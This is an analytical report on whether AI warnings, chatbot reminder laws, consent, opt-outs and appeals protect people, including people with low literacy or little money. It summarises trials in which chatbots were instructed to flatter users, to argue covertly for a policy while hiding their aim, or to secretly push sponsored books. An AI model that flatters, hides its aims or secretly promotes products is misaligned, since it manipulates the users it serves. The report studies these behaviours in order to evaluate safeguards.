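Several teams ran randomised trials of warnings on AI systems in 2026. Most found that a warning can slightly lower people's opinion of a chatbot without much changing whether they follow its advice. A few labels did better, apparently because they told people something new or left them little to work out.

### The stages a warning has to pass

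A person may understand a warning but not believe it, or believe it but decide that complying is too much trouble. The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues presented his widely used model of warnings in *Warnings and Risk Communication* (1999). In simplified form, it has five stages: attention, comprehension, belief, motivation and behaviour. A warning that fails at one stage usually has no effect at the later ones.

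A chatbot might show the line "AI can make mistakes, so check medical information with a doctor" under every health answer. The warning can only work if people notice it and read it. Someone who reads slowly is likely to spend her effort on the answer and skip the small print, and if she talks to the chatbot aloud, she may never see the warning. A daily user who reads well probably stopped noticing it months ago.

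A slow reader may know every word in a warning and still not connect "medical information" with her question about how much syrup to give a coughing child. Repetition does little harm to comprehension, since a daily user needs to understand the warning only once.

Repetition does much more damage to belief in the warning. If, hypothetically, one health answer in 200 contained a dangerous mistake, a regular user would probably see the warning under more than 100 good answers before she met a bad one. By then, experience would have given her reason to ignore the warning. In Wogalter's model, later stages can also affect earlier ones, so a person who has decided that a product is safe stops looking for warnings on it.

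Motivation to follow a warning depends heavily on how hard it is to comply. In laboratory studies by Wogalter and others, people handling chemicals were less likely to put on gloves and masks if they had to walk some way to fetch them. Seeing a doctor is much harder for someone four hours from the nearest clinic. A bare disclosure such as "AI can make mistakes" rarely changes what people do, because it recommends no action. A bigger, brighter banner might attract more attention, but it wouldn't make a doctor easier to reach.

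*The Transparency Trap* (2026), a survey study of disclaimers on AI-generated, financial and medical information, offers hints of failure at two of these stages. Participants rated how much a disclaimer influenced them, and the averages were almost the same for AI (3.24), finance (3.27) and medicine (3.23). For AI content, a banner at the top of the page scored 3.11, against 3.12 with no disclaimer. Differences that small can't prove that people had learned to ignore top banners. A stronger hint comes from one respondent, who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased their confidence in it.

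### A banner on a flattering chatbot

The most careful test of a warning on an AI system concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions before collecting data. They recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the answers of 2,610. Participants had to have been through a dispute very similar to one of four the researchers described, such as leaving someone out or making someone uncomfortable.

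Each participant discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. The groups differed only in the banner that stayed above the chat throughout. One group saw no banner. A second group read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last group read the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

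Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, said how far they thought they had been in the right, and answered three questions about repairing the conflict, such as whether they should apologise. The table gives the effect of each banner compared with no banner, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
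| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

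The effects of the two flattery warnings in the first four rows are statistically significant, but the effects in the last two rows are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but do not reliably reduce its influence on them.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the effects on trust are tiny too. The largest was 0.18, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw that banner would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who saw none about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the banner had no effect. In a trial of this size, an effect of 0.11 on trust in performance is hard to distinguish from one of 0.09 on people's belief that they were right. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. For belief in being right, the margins of error for the two flattery warnings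 reach 0.19 and 0.20, so the researchers could not rule out a benefit of 0.15. They could rule it out for willingness to repair under the longest warning. Overall, the banners seem to have had very little effect on anything the researchers measured.

The trial also tested the banners under more favourable conditions than daily life. Participants saw the warning for the first time, in a paid task, after passing an attention check. About 60% were between 25 and 44. They reported what they thought they should do, and nobody followed up to see who apologised. Every group talked to the same flattering model, so the trial couldn't measure how much of the flattery's harm any banner removed. Another model might also flatter more subtly than this one, which was instructed to flatter.

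The banners may have done so little because none of them changed how much people felt that the chatbot understood, accepted and cared for them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through that feeling, which a sentence about the system's habits does not change. They also note that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

### Laws that rely on reminders

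According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can keep up a relationship over many of them. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine start in 2027. New York's reminder rule is in *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025), and California's is in *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025). California has already passed a replacement for its rules on minors, Adam's Law (text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

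| | New York, from November 2025 | California's SB 243, from January 2026 | California's Adam's Law, main duties from July 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets reminders | Every user | Users the operator knows are minors | Users under 18 |
| How often | At the start of a chat (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | At least every three hours | "Periodically" during long chats |
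| Message | The user is not talking to a human | Take a break; the chatbot is artificial | The child is talking to an AI, in words a child can follow |
| Other duties | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis line | Crisis protocol, limits on sexual content for minors, yearly reports from July 2027 | Time limits, no memory of past chats by default, independent audits |

SB 243 also requires a notice to adults, but only where a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

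A 15-year-old in Los Angeles who talks to a companion chatbot for two and a half hours every evening may never see the three-hour reminder to take a break, if each evening counts as a new conversation. In New York, the same teenager would see one notice a day, at the start of the conversation.

Both states have since moved towards controlling what the chatbot does. Adam's Law limits a child to one hour per session and two hours per day unless a parent changes the limits. By January 2028 and every two years after that, operators must also test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. That is more testing than most laws on warnings require, though a child can find and understand a notice without acting on it. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and most new duties start on 1 July. The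 law removes SB 243's reminder for minors without delaying the removal until July, so California seems likely to have no such reminder in force for six months.

New York went further in October 2026, with a law that takes effect on 1 January. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) makes it unlawful to offer a companion that flatters users, claims human emotions or professes a relationship with them, unless the operator has established that the user is an adult. The reminder rule still applies, so adults can be offered a chatbot that flatters them as long as they are told it isn't human, a notice close to the banner that changed nothing in the experiment. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst, Justine Gluck, who points out that several of the banned behaviours are loosely defined, so operators may struggle to tell them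 from ordinary responsiveness.

### Could reminders do harm?

Bores, a New York lawmaker, defended the chatbot reminders when the state adopted them. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Bores accepts that people know they are talking to an AI but says they start treating it like a human anyway. On this view, a reminder interrupts a growing attachment and gives the user a chance to step back.

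Linnea Laestadius, a public-health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, think that reminding people a chatbot is not human could go wrong. Their opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), draws on other people's studies and reports no trial of reminders.

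The best-supported criticism of reminders is that attached users already know the chatbot is an AI. Several studies found this, and newer work supports it. Namvarpour and Chang (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, examined accounts of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots and found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. Such users learn nothing new from a reminder, so the information itself is unlikely to loosen the attachment. This doesn't refute Bores, whose argument depends on reminders interrupting the user.

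Another argument is that reminding people a chatbot is a machine could strengthen their attachment to it. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or spread gossip at school, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. Research supports both of these points, but the idea that a notice every three hours makes anyone confide more is a guess.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about people who have nobody else. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Laestadius saying that a reminder "may backfire by making them feel even more alone." Some users report sadness that their companion isn't human. The two researchers add that in extreme cases a reminder might contribute to suicidal thoughts, but the evidence for this is the thinnest, resting largely on what a very small number of young people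 wrote before they died. Two teenagers, for example, repeatedly wrote "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community about moving to alternate realities. In Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether interest in such communities led to risky chatbot use, or whether outside stress and mental-health struggles drove both the chatbot use and the wish to shift.

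The claim that reminders cause harm is plausible but untested, much like the claim that they help. The two researchers want studies of when to send a reminder and when to hold it back, such as during an emotionally intense conversation. They do not ask lawmakers to abandon reminders.

### Labels that did more

Fact-checkers' labels on false news are the strongest evidence that a warning can work. Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants. Everyone judged true and false posts, and some people saw warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were smaller but still substantial, at 12.9% and 16.7%.

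Ibrahim and colleagues propose a reason why a label might not reduce the effect of flattery, though it does reduce the effect of a false headline. People can easily give up a belief about the outside world, but flattery concerns the user's view of herself, which she has good reason to keep. This is a good hypothesis, but two other trials suggest it can't be the whole explanation.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels on political persuasion, which is about the world. In July 2026, days before an EU rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves took effect, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a label, their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label and a banner that stayed up throughout, it rose by 13.1. Participants hadn't missed the label,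 but 98–99% of people in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had talked to an AI. (Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one, a reason to be careful with studies that measure attention by asking.)

A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. This is the best evidence from the recent AI trials that a disclosure can reduce a chatbot's influence. But the trial measured attitudes in a single sitting, and the researchers expect that the effect may fade with repetition. The disclosure also depends on the campaign telling the truth about its instructions, and it required more reading than the one that failed, which matters for people who read with difficulty.

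Warnings had a weaker effect when the outcome was a real choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive after the study, from a catalogue in which they had secretly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote those books. Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw the word "Sponsored" beside each one. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly different from the 61.2% without the warning and labels. Given the study's margins of error, the warning and labels might have cut such choices by as much as 12 percentage points, or not at all. They roughly doubled people's accuracy in naming the promoted books,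 from 17.9% to 35.1%.

"Sponsored" had most of the advantages of a fact-checker's label because it described particular books, made no comment on the buyer's character and appeared right beside the choice. One difference is that a fact-checker's label such as "False" gives the reader a conclusion, whereas a reader who sees "Sponsored" or "This chatbot is AI" has to work out why it matters and how far to discount what she hears. That takes practice with this kind of text, and people who read little have had the least. None of these trials varied only whether the label gave a verdict. A proper comparison would put "Sponsored" on some books and "Worse value than similar books" on others.

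A warning that a particular item is bad requires a system that can recognise bad items. For flattery, software would have to flag the specific chatbot reply that ignored the other person's side of a quarrel. A developer who can detect such replies well enough to label them can usually have the chatbot write better ones instead.

### Banners and interruptions

Bores hopes that interrupting people will work, and a step that stops them should be harder to ignore than a banner. The evidence so far suggests that interruption can make people warier without making them better judges. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of studies on how far people rely on AI, describes a randomised trial in which 400 people answered reasoning and estimation questions with AI help. The trial compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of low-confidence words in the AI's answers,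 and advice that only implied the answer, so that people had to work it out themselves. Each reduced blind acceptance of wrong answers in at least some versions of the task, but none generally helped people tell good advice from bad. Some participants grew more confident after relying on the AI badly.

Someone who lives near a doctor loses little by being slightly more suspicious. But a warning that lowers trust in correct and incorrect answers alike could leave a mother four hours from a clinic worse off, because she may lose more by ignoring a correct answer than she gains by doubting a wrong one.

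Interruptions also tend to require more of people. *AI Watchdog* (2026) compares briefings before a chat with prompts during it, in versions with and without a step that forces the user to think. In the briefing version, that step is to write an example of a manipulative message, which may well make a fluent writer more attentive, but anyone who struggles to write would probably give up on it. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings about specific risks inside people's own chatbot conversations, and recommends cutting redundant warnings and adding controls over how often they appear. Everyone in that study used the chatbot first without the warnings and then with them, so a change in behaviour could have come from different tasks or from knowing what the researchers were looking for.

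### Who the trials leave out

Ibrahim's team used an online panel, as did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and such panels recruit people who can find a study, read its instructions and type their answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set quotas for sex, age and party, but not for education or reading skill. Salvi and colleagues recruited only frequent readers of e-books, who are even less like the people at issue here. None of the three studies set out to include adults with low literacy, although one in four adults across the OECD reads at Level 1 or below. The researchers behind the in-chat warnings say their findings may not carry over to other languages or to less experienced users.

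Trials that left out people who do not read fluently cannot show whether warnings would work worse for them. A spoken warning might help them more than it helps a fluent reader, because they get no other sign on the screen that something is wrong.

A trial that could settle the question would recruit in person at clinics, benefits offices and adult-education classes, and would test reading skill at the start. People would use a chatbot on their own phones, in their own language, for two or three months. One group would get no warning, a second would get the usual banner, and a third would hear a short spoken verdict at risky moments, such as "Don't give this dose before you ask the pharmacist." A fourth group would also get no warning, but would use a model modified to make fewer dangerous mistakes.

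The researchers would record whether people rang the pharmacist, what dose they gave, and whether they ignored correct advice. They would compare the first week with the tenth to see how repetition changes people's behaviour. To detect an effect of 0.15, the size Ibrahim's team looked for, they would need about 700 people in each group, or 2,800 in total. All of them would have to be low-literacy readers for the result to hold for that population, and a comparison with fluent readers would require more people. If the spoken verdict still worked in the tenth week, supporters of notice would have a strong answer to their critics. If only the changed model helped, a developer could hardly keep counting the banner as protection for these users.

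Researchers should test reminders on companion chatbots in a separate trial among lonely people, with clinicians watching for distress and a way to stop the trial early. New York's law complicates this because an operator there can't lawfully leave one group without reminders. Researchers could include such a group in a state without that rule. In New York, they could still vary the wording and send some users reminders more often than every three hours, because the statute sets only a minimum.

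## Whether consent and opt-outs protect people who cannot easily refuse

Unlike warnings, which only alert people, consent and opt-outs let them refuse, and the organisation then has to stop. This protects only people who know they have a choice, are able to make it, and can refuse without serious loss. The first two conditions cover most of the steps from notice to action, but the third is a separate matter.

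Consent and opt-outs fail different people for different reasons. A software engineer may never hear that a company has started training AI on her photos, though she could safely object. A warehouse worker may read every line of a monitoring form and sign it because the rent is due. Publicity would help the engineer but not the warehouse worker, who needs a rule about what an employer may ask. Someone who has heard of an opt-out but can't get past its identity check needs a simpler procedure.

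### Knowing: Meta and European posts

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started training its AI models on public posts by adults in the EU. It had planned to begin in June 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), Meta postponed after feedback from regulators, worked closely with the Irish data protection authority, and added a right to object and measures to de-identify the data. The new start date was 27 May 2025.

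Meta did not ask users for consent. It relied on the "legitimate interests" provision of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets an organisation use personal data without permission if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Those people may object, but Meta could use the public posts of anyone who did not.

Objecting to Meta's use of personal data for AI training was fairly easy for people who knew they could. According to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), users filled in a form in the app, did not have to give a reason, and received a confirmation. They could still use Meta's chatbot. Because refusing took so little effort, the case is a good test of whether people knew they could refuse.

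Meta's opt-out had gaps even for people who found it. An objection covered only future training, so anyone who heard about the plan in July was too late to keep out any data Meta had already used. It didn't cover photos of the objector on other people's accounts, and users couldn't object to training on their conversations with the chatbot. People without an account could object, but they had to use a longer form and send supporting documents.

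The best numbers come from one side of the dispute, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025), which had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action when it commissioned the survey. The Gallup Institute surveyed 1,000 Germans who used Facebook or Instagram at least once a month. In June 2025, 73% of them had heard of Meta's plans to train AI on user data, but only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data (10% of men and 4% of women).

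Most people who knew about Meta's plan may have learned of it from the news. A smaller company making the same change would get no news coverage, so its users would have only the notification. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60. Young people have probably had the most practice with apps, so their lower recall looks more like inattention than lack of skill.

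The survey has weaknesses beyond its sponsor. It relies on people's memory of what they saw, which the British trial of political chatbots showed to be imprecise. The other 93% may include many who don't mind, since not wanting something is weaker than opposing it. noyb's estimate that 68.5 million Europeans never heard of the plan is also shaky, because it applies a German result to the whole EU and because 27% of the 274 million users it cites would be 74 million, not 68.5 million.

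Meta rejected noyb's accusations and called its plan "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data for AI training* (2025). Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) reports that the Irish authority reached a decision favourable to Meta and that on 23 May a Cologne court refused a German consumer organisation's request for an injunction, while the Hamburg authority remained critical.

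Whether a legitimate interest is strong enough depends partly on what users can reasonably expect, and noyb argues that people who never heard of the plan could not have expected it. Meta's defenders can answer that the test concerns a reasonable user, who knows that strangers can copy a public post. That may settle what the law allows, but an opt-out doesn't protect the 27% who didn't know there was anything to object to.

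### Being able: one request to every data broker

Data brokers collect and sell personal information about people who never gave it to them directly. Californians have had a legal right for years to make brokers delete their data, but they had to contact each company separately. In January 2026 the state opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one request to all registered brokers, now more than 650.

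A Californian who has heard of DROP must first prove that she lives in the state, then give her name, her date of birth and at least one other identifier, such as a phone number or email address. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), she may have to enter and verify the same details twice because the platform, to protect her privacy, doesn't keep what she typed for the residency check. Still, PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the average request takes eight minutes.

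CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) describes a process that requires little more from a person once she has submitted a request. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download the list of requests, compare it with their own records and delete any matches within 45 days. The list holds scrambled codes instead of names and numbers, so a broker learns whom a request concerns only if it already has that person's data. She doesn't have to ask again, because brokers must also delete anything they collect about her later. Results can take 90 days to appear, and she needs a personal code to see them.

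People who share a phone may get less from the same request. If a broker finds that the details match several people, it can keep the data as long as it stops selling it. This could easily happen to a household with one number, like the one in the benefits case.

About 325,000 people had signed up by 10 July 2026, or 0.8% of the state's roughly 39 million residents. By early October the total was over 550,000, or 1.4%. Brokers had deleted data for 99% of the people who signed up, and for 70% of them, at least 100 brokers had done so.

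The identity check seems to stop few of those who reach it. About 98% of people who try it pass, and roughly 1% need a member of staff to review their case. In its first eight weeks the platform had 242,000 sign-ups and more than 6,500 support requests. About half of those requests were for a residency review, or roughly one for every 75 sign-ups. The check still bothers people who pass it. *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update* (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026) reports that 19% of the feedback up to mid-July concerned verification, more than any other category except thanks.

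The 98% pass rate covers only people who had already found the site, owned a suitable device and decided to start. It leaves out anyone who saw the request for personal details and closed the page. A check against existing records probably also works worst for people with few records, such as recent arrivals and people with no bank account, but an overall pass rate can't show that.

Much of the shortfall in sign-ups arises before people reach the form. White, in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*, reports a survey by California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, in which only 20% of consumers had heard of the agency. It has since tried to raise awareness with $7.9 million for marketing, brochures in laundromats and contact with senior centres, and *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) announced materials in eight languages. The marketing budget comes to about $23 for each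 of the 345,000 people who had signed up by mid-July, though it also paid for other work.

### An opt-out that reached mass scale

The US Do Not Call registry shows that an opt-out can attract a large part of a population. It opened in June 2003 and lets people tell telemarketers not to call their number. People had registered about 50 million numbers when enforcement began that October, and the list now holds over 250 million.

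| | Do Not Call registry | California's DROP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How people meet the harm | The phone rings during dinner | They seldom see it, and may never have heard of the companies |
| What they must prove | That they control the number, by calling from it or answering an email | That they live in California, and then that the phone or email is theirs |
| What they need | Any phone, or a web connection | A computer or smartphone |
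| How they know it worked | Fewer sales calls | A status page that opens with a code |
| Uptake | About 50 million numbers in three months | About 550,000 people in nine months |

The most important difference between the Do Not Call registry and data-broker opt-outs is probably that people noticed the harm the registry addressed. Every sales call reminded them why they might want to register, and news of the registry spread across the country. Someone whose location is sold by a broker gets no such reminder. Registering was also easy. Someone who read with difficulty could call a free number from the phone she wanted to protect and follow spoken instructions, and the registration covered everyone else who answered that phone.

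The comparison doesn't show how much each feature contributed. People may dislike interruptions more than data sales, in which case even a perfect DROP would have fewer users. The registry's total counts phone numbers, so it doesn't show who registered them. And an opt-out protects people only from companies that obey it. Scammers ignore the list, and Americans still file about two million complaints a year about unwanted calls.

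### When somebody else presses "allow"

Some people never get to choose because someone else chooses for them. For *(Mis-)Informed Consent*, Pervez, Ullah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 factory workers in Lahore, Pakistan, all of whom said they had trouble with text-heavy phone screens. Android apps must ask before they use a phone's contacts, location or camera, yet 28 of the workers did not recall an app ever asking. After the researchers showed them a picture of such a request, seven still said they had never seen one.

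Eight of the workers relied on a relative or shopkeeper to install apps for them. The permission request appeared while the helper was using the phone, so the owner never saw it, but Android would have recorded a valid permission. One worker said the girl who downloaded things for her had told her the data was safe.

The researchers also showed the workers the privacy policy of a real finance app. Seventeen could not read beyond single letters, and only two could read the policy, understand it and explain it. Language caused much of the difficulty, because policies and phone menus there are mostly in English, while several of the workers could read some Urdu.

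Pervez and colleagues examined 50 apps from the Pakistani app store, mostly for loans, gambling and trading, and found that 40 requested more access than their purpose required. Loan apps often requested access to call logs and text messages. Earlier research they cite found that lenders used borrowers' contact lists to threaten and shame them through friends and relatives. Nobody had asked those friends and relatives for permission.

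This is a small study of one factory, and 20 of the workers said they had no direct experience of financial apps, so it doesn't show that these workers were harmed. The researchers also played the workers spoken Urdu policy summaries written by a language model and showed them pictures of worst cases, such as a stranger watching a family's home. The workers became much warier, but the pictures were alarming by design, there was no comparison group, and some of the published percentages add up to more than 100. The result is a reason to try spoken summaries, but it isn't enough to conclude that people understood the choice better.

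### Refusing: iris scans for 7,000 shillings

Worldcoin gives people cryptocurrency for letting a device scan their irises, and uses the scans to create a digital identity meant to prove that the holder is human. In Kenya the reward was worth about 7,000 shillings (50 US dollars). That is about three and a half months of Kenya's cash transfers for older and very poor people, which pay 2,000 shillings a month. Over 300,000 people in Kenya enrolled, according to the law firm Michalsons.

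In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, decided on 5 May 2025, the High Court of Kenya held that participants' consent was not free, specific or informed. The companies had argued that participation was voluntary and informed, and that they had not paid ordinary money for data. The reward could be irresistible to vulnerable people who knew nothing about their rights, and the judge described the project as "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens." Agents had also often installed the app and accepted the terms on people's behalf, much as the helpers in Lahore did.

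The reasoning on inducement is open to challenge. Unlike a threat, which takes something away from a person who refuses, an offer leaves her no worse off if she declines. Someone who understood the scan and wanted the 50 dollars might fairly complain that the judge had removed an option she liked. The passage also moves quickly from the concern that people might feel pressured to the conclusion that they did not consent freely, without citing any participant's account.

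But poverty makes an offer harder to refuse. A person with savings can weigh a lasting record of her iris against 50 dollars and decide the price is too low, but someone who needs the 50 dollars for food this week can hardly consider risks that may appear in ten years. The other findings strengthen the judge's conclusion, because people who were given a vague explanation while an agent pressed the buttons were poorly placed to make even a fair bargain.

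Michalsons concludes that nobody can buy consent to the use of biometric data. The Kenyan court's orders are narrower. They forbid the companies from collecting scans with consent obtained through the Worldcoin token, or without an adequate assessment of the risks to people's data. A Kenyan court could still accept consent given for a modest payment if people received a clear explanation and consented separately to each use.

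Five organisations brought the case, including the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, and the Law Society of Kenya. None had been scanned. The companies said the organisations should have complained to the data protection commissioner first, but Kenyan law allows only the people whose data is at stake to do that, so the judge let the case go ahead. She ordered the companies to destroy the scans within seven days, under the commissioner's supervision.

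The order applied to everyone's scans, including those of people who had not complained or even heard of the case. The commissioner's public warning in July 2023 had urged Kenyans to get proper information before giving up their data, so each person had to weigh that advice against the money.

### Consent as a condition of the job

Early in 2021 Amazon began installing cameras made by Netradyne in its delivery vans in the United States. The system uses AI to watch the road and the driver, and flags events such as a missed stop sign or a glance at a phone. In March the news site Motherboard reported that drivers had to sign a form consenting to the use of their biometric information, including photographs to confirm their identity. Drivers who refused could no longer deliver Amazon's packages.

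Most of these drivers work for small contractors, so the form came from another company, not from the employer they might have argued with. They knew about the cameras, and signing was easy. Some quit rather than agree, but a driver with no other job offer had to sign.

Amazon defended the cameras on safety grounds, saying that accidents had fallen by 48% in a trial. If that figure is sound, the cameras may have been worth having, and some drivers may have welcomed them. That would be a reason to allow the cameras under rules about what the company may record and how it may use the footage. The drivers' signed consent doesn't strengthen that argument, because they would have signed whether the cameras were helpful or oppressive.

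Consent laws don't always require that people be able to refuse. Illinois has one of the strictest biometric privacy laws in the United States, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan. But the law accepts a release that employees sign as a condition of employment, so an employer can fully meet the requirement without giving them a way to say no.

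### Indifference or inability

The data broker industry has a simpler explanation for low opt-out numbers, that most people don't care. In Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026), Jason Bier, a lawyer for one of the brokers, says that regulators have misjudged what consumers want and doubts that younger people will use DROP. If Bier is right, low uptake does little harm, because an opt-out doesn't need to serve people who don't want to use it.

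One way to test whether effort stops people from using a right is to reduce the effort, keep the right the same and see whether more people use it. California has come close to doing this. Under the old arrangement, 145 of about 570 brokers reported receiving no deletion requests in 2024, and another 130 reported fewer than 100 each. Since August 2026, 70% of DROP users have had their data deleted by at least 100 brokers. If that share holds for all 550,000 users, that makes over 38 million deletions. These people wanted their data deleted but had not been getting it done, either because of the effort or because they had never heard of the brokers.

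Even before DROP, Cuebiq, a broker that sells location data, reported 26 million deletion requests in 2024, far more than any other broker. It said this total included people's advertising choices and requests that partner companies had passed on. Requests seem to become common when people are offered the choice in something they already use, though this count may include many from the same person.

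None of this shows what the other 98.6% of Californians think. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they want before looking at what they did. Suppose that 40 of every 100 users of a service object to AI training and 4 of those 40 opt out. The opt-out protects a tenth of the people it is for. If only 5 object and 4 of them opt out, it protects four-fifths of them, although the uptake is the same 4%. The German survey helps estimate how many people object, since it shows how few wanted the training. Anyone judging Meta's opt-out would also need to know how many users opposed the training and how many of those opted out.

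People's clicks on consent requests don't reliably show what they want. For *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) showed people eight invented news sites that asked to track them and offered nothing in return. Most of the 228 participants agreed to every request, even when the design did not push them to. In a second experiment, with 255 people, the researchers preselected refusal or made agreeing harder, and more people refused. A firm preference would not depend on which button was preselected. The participants also reported giving their choices little thought, which suggests they agreed out of habit more than approval.

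The effort it takes to refuse is easier to measure than whether people want to refuse. Guo and Wei (2026), in *The Privacy Placebo*, tried an automated measure of the effort needed to reach a refusal button on 500 websites. Such a measure could at least identify pages where a low refusal rate is poor evidence of what visitors want.

For people with little schooling or money, the most important comparison is between groups. Among people who say they want to opt out, indifference would not explain a lower opt-out rate for those who read with difficulty than for fluent readers. A single total for California hides any such gap. The privacy agency already leaves brochures in laundromats, so it could look for the gap cheaply by sending staff with tablets to a random half of them and offering to fill in the request on the spot. If many customers accepted there and few signed up from the brochure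 alone, the form or the lack of a device had been stopping them. If few accepted the help, that would support Bier's argument that people are indifferent.

High uptake is also hard to interpret when people cannot easily refuse. The more than 300,000 enrolments in Kenya might reflect enthusiasm for digital identity or a shortage of cash, and offering the same scan without the money would soon show which. For Amazon's drivers, the useful figure would be the number who refused the cameras and kept their routes, but the form was written so that no driver could do both.

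## Whether appeals and complaints catch wrong decisions

An appeal starts only after a decision has gone against someone, so it is often the last chance to correct a mistake. It can correct the individual decision, so that the woman with the shared phone gets her payments back. It can also reveal a recurring kind of mistake to whoever runs the system, so that they can fix it for everyone, including people who never complained.

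Appeals can mislead an agency about which faults are most serious when some groups appeal less than others. Suppose a benefits system misreads the payslips of 1,000 office workers and the phone records of 1,000 people who share a phone. Both faults do the same amount of harm, but 300 of the office workers appeal and only 20 of the people who share a phone do. The agency receives 15 appeals about payslips for every appeal about phone records, so it will fix the payslip fault first, and it may dismiss the other 20 appeals as unfounded.

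### Health insurance refusals in 2024

Some of the best figures on how many people appeal come from American health insurance. Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, covers 33 million of them through private insurers, under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve expensive care, such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay, before the patient receives it.

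*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so appeals at least partly reversed roughly 9% of all refusals.

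The 80.7% alone does not show that an insurer's appeals work, because nobody knows how many of the other 3.6 million refusals were wrong. The table uses three guesses for that number, with every reversal counted as the correction of a mistake.

| If unappealed refusals deserved reversal | Wrong refusals that stood | Share of wrong refusals that appeals corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As often as appealed ones (81%) | 2.9 million | 12% |
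| Half as often (40%) | 1.5 million | 21% |
| A tenth as often (8%) | 0.3 million | 57% |

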